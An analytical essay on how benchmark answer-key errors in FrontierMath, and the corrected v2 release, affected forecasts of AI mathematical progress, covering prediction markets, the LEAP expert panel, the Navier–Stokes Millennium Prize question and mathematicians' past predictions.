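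Epoch AI audited the full benchmark after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that Epoch AI first had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems, then asked mathematicians to review them one by one. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that it would release corrected scores once people had checked the flagged errors. It released v2 on 12 June.

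| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The second reviewers must have overlooked most of the mistakes, because chance cannot explain the gap between the first estimate of 5% and the final count of 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of just 20 would have contained at most one flawed problem about three times in 10,000. The reviewers' misses are understandable, since checking an answer properly can mean repeating days or weeks of the author's work.

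Answer keys become much easier to check once models can solve the problems. When several careful attempts agree with each other but not with the answer key, a mathematician has good reason to look again. A benchmark's error rate may therefore stay hidden until models approach the maximum score, which is too late to help most forecasters.

Some of the problems that Epoch AI corrected were probably solvable before, perhaps because their errors were minor. If the errors in Tiers 1–3 were spread evenly, about 166 of the 290 private problems had none. Models had already matched the old reference answers to 165 problems by October 2025, when GPT-5 was scoring below 30% in a single attempt. They had probably not solved nearly every error-free problem by then, so some of the 165 likely contained errors. That would put the highest possible score on v1 of Tiers 1–3 somewhat above 57%, which fits the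 earlier estimate that about a third of the problems had fatal errors.

The corrections raised scores a great deal but largely preserved the ranking of the models. Every model that solves a problem loses a point if the reference answer is wrong, so the strongest models lose the most points but usually stay ahead. If 40% of the answers are wrong, two models that can solve 60% and 90% of the problems will score 36% and 54%. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 18, so luck can more easily reverse the order. This is the main argument that v2 is a fairer test of how much mathematics the models can do.

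### How GPT-5.5 went from 35% to 73%

GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of what the corrections did, because it has a score on each version. Its 35% on v1 corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems and its 73% on v2 to 30 of 41. (The Decoder gives the second score as about 75%, which is less than one problem higher.)

The number of private problems fell by seven, so all seven removed problems were private. If the 12 corrected problems were private too, the 41 problems in v2 consist of 29 that Epoch AI left unchanged and 12 that it corrected.

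Removing seven problems that GPT-5.5 had failed would have raised its score only to 17/41, or 41%. To reach 30, the model needed 13 more correct answers, but there were only 12 corrected problems. It must have solved nearly all of those 12, plus at least one unchanged problem that it had missed before. Some luck on the unchanged problems is normal. Each of GPT-5 Pro's two runs, for example, solved two problems that the other did not. With a similar gain of two or three, GPT-5.5 would still have needed 10 or 11 of the 12 corrected problems.

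This is a surprisingly good result on the corrected problems, since GPT-5.5 had solved only 17 of the 29 unchanged problems (59%) on v1. If it had solved the corrected problems at the same rate, its v2 score would have been about 59% instead of 73%.

The way Epoch AI found the errors probably explains the difference. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that searched for them, and a model is most likely to detect a wrong answer when it can work out the right one. Errors in problems that neither model could solve were more likely to be missed. The corrected problems therefore tended to be ones that current models could handle, and some of the errors still in v2 may be in the problems that are hardest for them.

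### Did the models shape the benchmark?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, had access to many of its problems, and was the first to report the unexpected number of errors. One of its models then helped select which problems to recheck. A sceptic could reasonably worry that the new version favours the models that helped produce it.

Epoch AI's answer is that models only flagged possible errors, and mathematicians decided whether a problem was wrong and what the correct answer was. That protects against a model replacing a correct answer with its own mistake. It protects less against bias in which problems were reviewed, because the mathematicians started from the models' flags.

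The scores show no sign of favoring OpenAI. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 15 points on Tier 4, even though GPT-5.5 had been used in the search. But an Anthropic model had been used too, so this comparison can't detect an advantage that both companies share. A better check would be whether a model from a third company, such as Google, also gained more on the corrected problems than the unchanged ones.

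The scores also put an upper limit on the effect of the corrections. GPT-6 Astra missed one of the 41 problems, so it solved at least 28 of the 29 that Epoch AI never changed, or 97%. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41, so it solved at least 24 of the unchanged ones, or 83%. Even if the seven removed problems had all been sound and GPT-6 Astra had failed every one, it would have scored 40/48, or 83%. The choice of problems may have raised GPT-5.5's score, but it cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score.

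### How much of the miss came from the corrections?

The traders' median in February was 64%, 34 points below GPT-6 Astra's score. One way to estimate how much of this error came from the corrections to the problems is to estimate what GPT-6 Astra would have scored on v1. It would have answered 28 or 29 of the unchanged problems correctly and, if the errors in the others were fatal, few of the rest, for a score of 58–60% on the 48 private problems.

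On this estimate, new models raised the record from 31% to about 60%, and the corrections added the other 38 points. The traders had expected new models to raise it to 64%, so they were about right on the test as it stood in February, and the corrections caused the entire miss.

This overstates the traders' accuracy, because 60% was roughly the highest score that v1 allowed. Traders who forecast 64% expected models to still fail about a third of the problems in December, but GPT-6 Astra was failing almost none by September.

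A fairer comparison uses the forecast the same traders would have made if they had known about the errors. GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers were 31% of the private problems but 52% of the 29 that turned out to be sound. The traders expected the score to rise from 31% to 64%, an increase of about 1.4 in log-odds. The same increase from 52% would have given a forecast of 81%. By this measure, the hidden errors account for 17 of the 34 points by which the forecast was too low, and the other 17 arose because models improved faster than the traders expected.

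Forecasts derived from general ability show a similar split. Ajeya Cotra expected an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 169 by the end of 2026 and set her Tier 4 forecast at whatever score that implied. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 and scored 19%. If Tier 4 scores rise with ability at the same rate as scores on Tiers 1–3 (a slope of 0.14), an ECI of 169 implies about 65%, almost exactly the traders' median. Counting only the sound problems raises Gemini 3 Pro's starting score to 31% and the forecast to 79%.

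A gap of 19 points remains even though GPT-6 Astra's ECI was only 166. Even its Math-ECI of 170, as estimated by Epoch AI, leads to a forecast of only about 81%. The conversion may be partly at fault, because its slope comes from an easier set of problems. Still, both calculations suggest that about half of the miss would have remained with a perfect answer key.

### What hidden errors do to a trend

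Suppose that a model can solve a share S of the problems and that a share e of the reference answers are wrong. If the model never matches a wrong answer, its measured score will be

M = (1 − e) × S.

With e = 0.4, a real improvement of 10 points appears as 6. Correcting the answer key multiplies every score by about 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7, although the models have not changed. A trend line fitted to scores from both before and after the correction would therefore overstate progress.

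The effect on a predicted date can be large. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine private problems in November 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 about three and a half months later. The table extrapolates from these two scores to 90%, assuming the log-odds keep rising at the same rate.

| | All 48 problems | 29 sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 62% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.96 | 1.29 |
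| Further rise needed for 90% | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| Predicted date of 90% | January 2027 | July 2026 |

Both columns use the same models and the same number of correct answers, and differ only in the assumed error rate. The second forecast was close to what happened: Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September. Some of that accuracy is luck, because each score has a standard error of at least 5 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost up to three correct answers to technical failures.

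In March, a forecaster who trusted the published error rate of 5% would have predicted a score of 90% in mid-December, while one who suspected a rate of 40% would have predicted it in late July. Uncertainty about the answer key alone therefore moved the predicted date by almost five months, on top of the uncertainty about future models. A forecaster who cannot measure the error rate can at least try several values and widen the forecast accordingly.

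Hidden errors could also have caused the opposite mistake later. If Epoch AI had not corrected the faulty problems, scores would have levelled off at around 60% no matter how much models improved. Many people would probably have concluded that AI had reached a limit in research-level mathematics.

### Scoring the market

Whether the Manifold forecast was bad depends on which version of Tier 4 counts. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI updates Tier 4 and the new version has "comparable difficulty", the market resolves using the new version. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, makes the final decision. The rules also keep the 2025 market's limit on computing costs. If GPT-6 Astra's result counts, the market will resolve to the top range, because no later result can lower the record.

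The table shows the logarithmic score for that outcome and for the estimated result on v1. Lower is better.

| Result | Range | February forecast | May forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% on v2 | 90% or more | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 60% on v1 | 60–70% | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 58% on v1 | 50–60% | 1.47 | 1.90 |

Giving each of the eight ranges the same probability would score 2.08. On v2, the traders did much worse than that, and three more months of information did not help them. On v1, both forecasts would have beaten 2.08.

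Even without GPT-6 Astra, the outcome would have been in the top range or just below it. Claude Fable 5's 36 correct answers amount to 87.8%, which falls in the 80–90% range and would give the two forecasts scores of 2.41 and 2.12. 量子位 reports Claude Fable 5's result as 90.2%, which would be 37 correct answers. One more correct answer would have moved the outcome into the top range, which had a 4% probability.

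A well-informed trader could have profited from the market's rules before June. Epoch AI promised corrected scores on 11 May, and the rules required the market to use a comparable update. Together, these made high scores much more likely, even if nobody's view of AI had changed. On 16 June, four days after v2 appeared, traders in Manifold's broader market put the chance of reaching 80% at 98.9% on Tier 4 and 99% on Tiers 1–3.

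That market followed the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. Its 86% forecast for Tiers 1–3 in April came true, although a score of 80% was probably impossible on the problems in use at the time of the forecast.

Metaculus handled the change differently in its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the best results before September 2026 and drew 143 forecasters. It annulled the Tier 4 part, presumably because of the new version, and resolved the other three benchmarks normally. Forecasters who had correctly expected very high Tier 4 scores therefore received no credit. Another Manifold market, on whether a model will reach 80% on Tiers 1–3, counts only results on the original benchmark, which leaves the same doubt about corrected answers as in the 85% market.

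### The last unsolved problem

Tier 4 was meant to stay difficult for longer than it has. Most of its authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field and then turned the result into a problem with a checkable answer. At release, models had solved only three of the 50 problems across all attempts, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

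GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September 2026, 14 months after the tier's release, and Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. The claim that AI has solved every problem pools all attempts by all models, whereas the 97.6% score comes from one attempt at each problem, with one failure.

Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. A shortcut had helped at least once before, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

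Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but it lets a model look up a result that the problem's author may have spent weeks proving. A problem's difficulty for its author can therefore be a poor guide to how long it will remain unsolved by models. Predictions of how long Tier 4 would last were likely to be too high if they were based on the time its authors had needed.

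## Expert panels on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems

Most of the forecasts discussed so far looked a year or two ahead, but expert surveys often look decades ahead. Some of the best-known come from AI Impacts, a research project that asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 to estimate when machines would reach a long list of milestones, including some in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such surveys invited only people who had published at leading AI conferences and paid them the same whether or not their forecasts were accurate. It adds that when questions are vague, two people with opposite views can both claim afterwards that they were right.

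In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and gave it a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by then. Little more than a year later, models had scored well above 75% on the corrected benchmark and an OpenAI system had solved one of the prize problems. Both forecasting questions remain open, however, and their rules could still favour forecasters who expected much less.

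### Who sits on the panel

LEAP has been running since June 2025 and should continue for at least three years. About once a month, its members answer five or six questions. In the first three rounds, or waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Mathematicians are not a separate group, although a few panellists describe themselves as mathematicians.

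People who join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as how closely someone follows AI research.

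Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

For some questions, panellists give a single probability. For others, such as the one about FrontierMath, they give three numbers: a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. If *x* is the forecast for quantile *q* and *y* is the result, the penalty is

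*q*(*y* − *x*) if the result is higher than the forecast, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if it is lower.

For the 25th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes overestimation three times as heavily as underestimation by the same amount. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving a number they think the result has a 75% chance of exceeding.

### FrontierMath by 2030

In the first wave, panellists forecast the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. They saw that o4-mini held the record in Epoch AI's tests, at 19%.

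| By the end of | Experts' median | Middle half of experts | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 50% |

The actual score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, and more than three-quarters of the experts had forecast less. It still fell within the typical expert's range, just below the median 75th percentile of 41.3%. The scoring rule gives the experts' three median answers a total penalty of about 9.4. It gives the public's answers 16.3, because the result was well above their 75th percentile of 35%.

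The AI Digest survey's median of 40% was closer, though partly by luck, because it mixed forecasts from before and after o3. LEAP's experts avoided one of that survey's mistakes by starting from Epoch AI's figure for the best model instead of one based on OpenAI's test. But they underestimated further progress, forecasting a rise of 12 points by the end of the year when the actual rise was almost 22.

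A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate. One panellist noted that the record had been rising by around 5 points every couple of months. At that pace, it would have risen from 19% in mid-April to about 40% at the end of December.

Many of those who gave low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat top of an S-shaped curve. That was an odd conclusion to draw from a score of 19%, because a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Progress would already have been slowing only if the ceiling was below 38%. Others doubted that companies cared enough about mathematics, or that language models could ever do it well. One mathematician on the panel called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines" without the conceptual creativity needed for advanced mathematics.

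In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, already higher than the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 and far above the public's.

This score may not count. According to Murphy and colleagues, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for tests on the April 2025 version. If that is impossible, it will settle the question with advice from at least three experts in evaluating AI. The errors in the April 2025 version might limit even a perfect solver to about 60–67%. The median forecast for 2030 could then be too high, and the most accurate panellists could be those who expected AI to stall at about 60%.

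### What the 23% measures

Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expect FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. This figure is the share of experts whose median forecast was at least 90%, not a 23% chance of saturation. Many people apparently answered exactly 90%, so the researchers averaged the share that includes those answers and the share that excludes them.

The share of experts whose median forecast is 90% or more can be very different from the probability they give to saturation. The share would be 0% if every expert gave saturation a 40% chance, because all their medians would be below 90%, and 100% if every expert gave it a 60% chance.

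The experts' other answers allow a rough estimate of the probability itself. The median 75th percentile for 2030 was 93%, so the typical expert saw a one-in-four chance of a score above 93%. The chance of a score above 90% must have been somewhat higher, perhaps 29%. The two quantities happen to be close in this case.

LEAP's first wave produced another 23%, about AI in general, which caused more confusion. The original report described it as the average expert's probability that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", meaning that AI could match or surpass the best people in most fields. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress unlikely might still expect a fair number of colleagues to choose it. The Forecasting Research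 Institute corrected the wording, but some panellists had probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster said he had.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

LEAP's second wave, on AI in science, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by each of three dates. At the time of the survey, only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved. The table shows the distribution of the experts' answers.

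| By the end of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% or more |

The experts' median probability of success by 2040 was 60%, but few of them may have held a view close to that. A quarter thought success was at most 30% likely, and another quarter thought it was at least 81% likely. Reporting only the median makes the panel look more settled than it was.

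Forecasts differed much more within each group than between groups. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical medians for 2030, so any relevant knowledge the experts had did not noticeably shift their median. The public's forecasts were similar too, although the public had been far more pessimistic than the experts about FrontierMath. AI specialists' forecasts also did not clearly differ from those of economists.

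Many of the optimists cited a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and would do so within 12 to 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team of 20 had reportedly been working on it for three years.

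Pessimists mostly ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate promotion. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Others pointed to the gap between the prize problems, which can occupy a whole career, and existing tests such as the Olympiad, where contestants have an afternoon to solve problems using known techniques. Models were also still solving less than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

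Several pessimists thought that the problems needed new concepts, which language models could not produce by recombining what they had learned. A panellist with a background in mathematics accepted that AI could find new results, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy. This reasonably described the public evidence in September 2025, but it was a mistake to treat it as a lasting limit of the technology when scores on hard mathematics were rising quickly.

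Past forecasting accuracy would not have helped readers choose between the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of its public panellists. On the Millennium question, those with worse scores tended to expect faster progress. The relationship was weak, but it is a reason not to assume that people who forecast politics or economics well will also forecast mathematics well. Superforecasters had made a similar error about the MATH dataset in 2022.

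### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of the LEAP paper, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains how he reached these numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution. The institute does this only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. A solution recognised by the end of 2027 would therefore have to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland thought the chance of that was negligible, so his 2% forecast had almost nothing to do with AI's ability.

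Mayland then considered how often anyone solves such problems. One solution in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes suggests a rate of 4% a year, but he thought this was too high because the problems are much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and the P versus NP problem from 1971. He estimated that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average.

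He did not turn this into a rate, but the choice of rate matters a great deal. One solution to seven problems over 100 years is one per 700 problem-years, so with six problems left, the chance of a solution would be 6/700, or about 0.9%, a year. The table compares the two rates, counting from September 2025 and ignoring the two-year wait.

| Assumed rate | Solution by end of 2030 | Solution by end of 2040 |
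|---|---|---|
| One in 25 years | 19% | 46% |
| One in 700 problem-years | 4% | 12% |

These figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The panel's median of 20% for 2030 is almost the same as the more generous rate, which may be a coincidence. The lower rate makes better use of history, but both rates come from a period when people worked without capable AI, and they apply only if the future resembles that period. Much of a forecast therefore has to come from beliefs about AI.

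Mayland considered Hassabis's statement the most important evidence of this kind. He could not judge the mathematics himself, so he tried to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating. He evidently gave the statement much more weight than most panellists. The head of a company has inside information about unpublished work but also an interest in promoting it, so ignoring such a statement completely is as hard to justify as accepting it outright.

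Traders on Manifold were more doubtful about that project. In a small market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, they gave a 22% chance that DeepMind and the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano would publish a solution in time. The chance that anyone would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems could have been higher.

Mayland was less sure what to conclude from benchmarks. He thought Tier 4 was somewhat closer to the prize problems than the Olympiad was, but the prize problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also noted Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. When he imagined that his forecast had failed, he decided that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it, because DeepMind's tools would only get better.

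Under his reading of the rules, his 2% forecast was the chance of publication by the end of 2025, and his 40% forecast was at most the chance of publication by the end of 2028. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from solutions that might be published between 2026 and 2028.

### A proof before the question resolves

On 8 September 2026, a year after the second wave, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations can break down in finite time. An internal AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a Lean version. Hassabis had named the right problem and was nearly right about the date, but a rival company produced a proof first.

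The proof undermines the argument that AI could not do this kind of mathematics, but it doesn't yet resolve LEAP's question. A yes requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, either by an AI or by people who say that AI helped them substantially. Without such reports by the deadline, the answer is no. The Forecasting Research Institute will consult five specialists to decide what counts as substantial help. A majority must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been produced without AI.

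These rules don't mention the prize. The first deadline could be met if the Clay Institute confirmed in 2027 that the proof was correct, even before awarding any money. Under Mayland's stricter reading it could not, because two years would not have passed since publication. The experts' median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many of them either had not noticed the two-year rule or did not think it applied. Panellists were therefore partly forecasting different events.

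The Brier scores for the 2027 deadline show how much depends on this reading. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Clay reports a solution in time | No report in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Start of the highest tenth, 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

If no report comes in time, a panellist who gave 2% because AI would never be creative enough would receive the same excellent score as Mayland, who gave 2% because of the waiting period. Events have already contradicted the first reason but not the second, and the scores would not reflect that difference. The written explanations LEAP collects are valuable because they let readers check the reasons as well as the numbers.

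The award might also miss the 2030 deadline. If a journal published the proof in the first half of 2027, the two-year wait would end in the first half of 2029, leaving the institute more than a year to act. But the award for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after publication of the solution. A similar delay after September 2026 would push this award to late 2033. The Lean version should speed up acceptance because a computer has checked every step, but it does not shorten the two-year wait.

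Traders betting on the prize itself faced the same rule. Octagon AI, which publishes analyses of prediction markets, reports that the price of an award before 2028 fell from 40% to 16% on 10 February 2026. It attributes the fall mainly to a lack of news about any solution. A solution published that day could not have completed the two-year wait until February 2028, so even 16% was much too high unless the institute made an exception or an older proof was waiting for recognition.

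### The Metaculus forecast of 2035

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or show that it is undecidable. A peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the work, but the question doesn't depend on the Clay Institute and has no two-year wait. The AI must also work independently, so a proof by mathematicians with substantial help from AI would count for LEAP but not for Metaculus.

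In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's proof, the median date on Metaculus was December 2035. The forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance to one after 2069. If a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2029 and it meets the independence condition, their logarithmic score will be 1.33, slightly worse than the 1.10 they would have scored by giving dates before 2030 a one-in-three chance.

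The error would look much worse measured in years. Publication in 2027 would be about eight years before the median forecast, although the forecasters had given a substantial chance to an early date. Only 17 people had taken part. Metaculus also keeps old forecasts in its estimate for some time, so the June figure may have reflected views formed before that year's progress.

Nine months earlier, LEAP's experts had given a probability of 20% for the end of 2030. The two figures look similar, but Metaculus's question had stricter criteria for the AI's contribution and looser ones for institutional confirmation of the result. Neither figure is a direct estimate of the probability that an AI would find a correct proof.

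### Did the panel's forecasts fit together?

A panel that expects rapid progress on a benchmark should usually expect more progress on open problems too. LEAP's two sets of forecasts are broadly compatible, though their details are harder to reconcile. The median expert expected models to fail a quarter of FrontierMath problems in 2030 and thought a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by then was unlikely.

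The typical expert gave saturation of Tiers 1–3 by 2030 a probability of about 29%, and gave an AI-assisted solution to a prize problem 20%. If an AI must saturate those tiers before it can help solve a prize problem, the chance of a prize solution after saturation would be 20/29, or about 70%. Hardly anyone on the panel argued that doing well on problems that take a specialist hours or days would make success this likely on problems that had resisted generations of mathematicians.

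The forecasts for 2027 are stranger. The typical expert's quartiles for the FrontierMath score were 38%, 55% and 70%. A smooth curve through these quartiles gives only about a 5% chance of a score above 90%. Yet the median probability of a prize solution by the same date was 10%, even though the Clay Institute would also have to confirm it.

This does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two surveys had partly different respondents and the medians on two questions may come from different people. People also tend to write 10% when they mean "unlikely", and that can be twice the probability they would give after more thought.

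The order could also be reversed, because a company needs to solve only one prize problem. It can choose the one that best suits its methods, build a specialised system and have mathematicians guide it for years. A FrontierMath record requires a model to answer hundreds of questions from many fields, usually with one attempt at each. Those who had DeepMind's project in mind could reasonably think that AI would help to solve Navier–Stokes while general models still failed many benchmark problems.

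GPT-6 Astra nearly completed Tier 4 in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof, so general ability and the prize solution arrived close together. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents of an unreleased model and had the proof within 88 hours. Many of the optimists had instead expected success to come from a long, specialised project.

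Underestimating how quickly general models would improve therefore probably caused the panel's low forecasts on both questions, so they should not count as two independent failures.

### Later waves

Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat earlier questions from the panel's second year to track how individuals change their minds. The first repeat, in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), was not about mathematics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that panellists again rated the effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium.

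Among people who answered both times, the average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point. In the same nine months, the FrontierMath record on Tiers 1–3 rose from 19% to 50%, so the panel's view of AI as a whole changed little despite a good deal of progress in mathematics. That may be reasonable, since AI could transform mathematics long before it transforms most of the economy.

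Wave 8 also included a question about METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As with FrontierMath in 2025, the experts expected progress but underestimated its speed.

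Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, dealt with major risks from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It closed two days before Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath and three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. Unlike their first forecasts, new forecasts from the original panellists on the prize problems would measure how soon they expect mathematicians and the Clay Institute to accept a proof that already exists.

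## What mathematicians predicted

LEAP had no separate group for mathematicians, and most of mathematicians' public predictions come from interviews, talks and essays. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, predicted that no AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by itself in the next ten years. Less than eight months later, an OpenAI system solved one. Litt and several others had argued that AI would do well on tests long before it could do research. They were right that the two abilities differ, but the delay between them was much shorter than they expected.

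### The interviews of 2024

To accompany FrontierMath, Epoch AI interviewed Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and Evan Chen. Tao, Gowers and Borcherds have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Chen is an expert on Olympiad problems. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research.

Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. He was sure it would not happen within a year and almost sure it would happen within a hundred. Ten is the geometric mean of those limits, so his guess may be little more than a rough order of magnitude. He distrusted claims that AI would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him that computers would never really understand chess.

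Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. He expected mathematicians to need a lot of experience working with AI first, although a "Manhattan project" might automate research within a decade. One obstacle was the shortage of training data, since a specialised topic may have only a dozen relevant papers. Mathematicians also publish their best proofs rather than their failed attempts, so models had few examples of how to change course when an approach fails.

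Epoch AI's article mentioned that developers could get around this obstacle by training models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which none of the four interviewees had raised. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the main causes of recent progress, along with more computing time per question, access to outside programs, and teams of agents that check each other's work.

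The three to four years in Tao's prediction end in late 2027 or 2028. The prediction may already be wrong, depending on what counts as unassisted research. In 2026, AI systems proved open conjectures without human help, but mathematicians had chosen nearly all of the problems.

Chen expected language models to be especially good at proposing conjectures, because they can search the literature of many fields at once. So far they have been much better at proofs. Yang-Hui He helped devise the Birch Test, which a conjecture passes if AI generates it automatically, it is precise enough to state, and it is hard and interesting enough for specialists to work on. In his view, no major conjecture by an AI has passed.

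Progress was faster in formalisation, the translation of proofs into a language such as Lean. Borcherds thought AI was already close to formalising a great deal of mathematics, and Tao expected a useful assistant within around five years. In September 2026, less than two years later, Claude completed a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. A human project with the same goal, led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, was likely to take most of a decade.

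### How long the problems would last

According to AI World, Tao expected the research-level problems in FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years". Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for Tier 4, recalls that people at the launch generally felt models would not exceed 5%. The following month, OpenAI announced a score of about 25%. Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called this far better than his team had expected so soon.

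Tao's prediction is hard to score because problems could "resist" AI in several senses. If "resist" means that models solve almost none of them, the prediction failed within three months of the launch, when OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 28% of Tier 3. If it means that models solve fewer than half, the prediction lasted longer but had failed by June 2026, 19 months after the launch, which is still less than "several years". That month, Claude Fable 5 missed 13% of the corrected Tiers 1–3. Tier 3 makes up about 40% of that set, so even if all the misses were in Tier 3, the model solved (40 − 13)/40 ≈ 68% of it.

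People who follow AI closely did not expect faster progress at the time. Respondents who answered the AI Digest survey before the o3 announcement had a median forecast of roughly 11% for the end of 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, who helped create FrontierMath, told Pillay that a system able to solve the benchmark would get close to automating many other areas of science and engineering within a couple of years. If that period starts with GPT-6 Astra's result, it ends around September 2028.

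### A golden age of collaboration

In 2000 Gowers predicted a short golden age in which people and computers would do mathematics together. By the 2024 interviews he expected AI eventually to do everything a human mathematician does, so people would no longer be needed. Borcherds also predicted a short period of collaboration, after which human intervention would only make the results worse.

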